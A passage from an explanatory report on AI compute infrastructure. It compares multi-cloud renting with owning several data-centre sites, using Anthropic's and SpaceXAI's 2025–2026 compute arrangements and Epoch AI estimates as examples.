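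The coalition would give allied governments something to inspect, tax and regulate, but US companies would still own much of the hardware and control the models. It would therefore spread influence over AI much less than Forethought's international project.

The best location for compute depends largely on the type of work. Pretraining can run almost anywhere, so it could benefit most from a country that supplies power quickly, but it also puts the newest weights in that country. Serving users exposes weights too, although a developer can send only older or less capable models abroad. Some customers need local service because of privacy laws.

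### Several suppliers or several sites

Renting from several cloud companies protects a developer against different risks than owning several sites does. The developer can keep working if one supplier raises prices, runs short of chips or ends a contract, but the suppliers own the machines and decide much of what happens on them.

Anthropic rents most of its compute from several suppliers, mainly Amazon and Google in 2025, with SpaceXAI and the cloud company CoreWeave added in 2026. This gives it Google's and Amazon's own chips as well as Nvidia's, so a shortage of one kind would not stop all its work. But it still depended heavily on one site at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the New Carlisle campus alone then had about 470,000 H100 equivalents, about two-fifths of Anthropic's total.

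SpaceXAI owns two sites, Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, which together had about 550,000 H100 equivalents at the end of 2025. Owning both let it rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic, for up to $15 billion a year according to Epoch AI. Both sites are in Memphis, so having two offers little protection against a regional disaster or a change in local rules. The deal also leaves Anthropic renting from a direct competitor, which might want its chips back when the contract ends.

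Renting chips can also make it harder to redirect them to safety work. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Anthropic's models through their services, which used roughly 10% of Anthropic's compute in 2025. Anthropic pays for those chips, but Epoch AI notes that a developer may not be able to move such compute to research. If Anthropic's safety team needed the chips after an incident, the company might first have to persuade the cloud providers to interrupt their customers.
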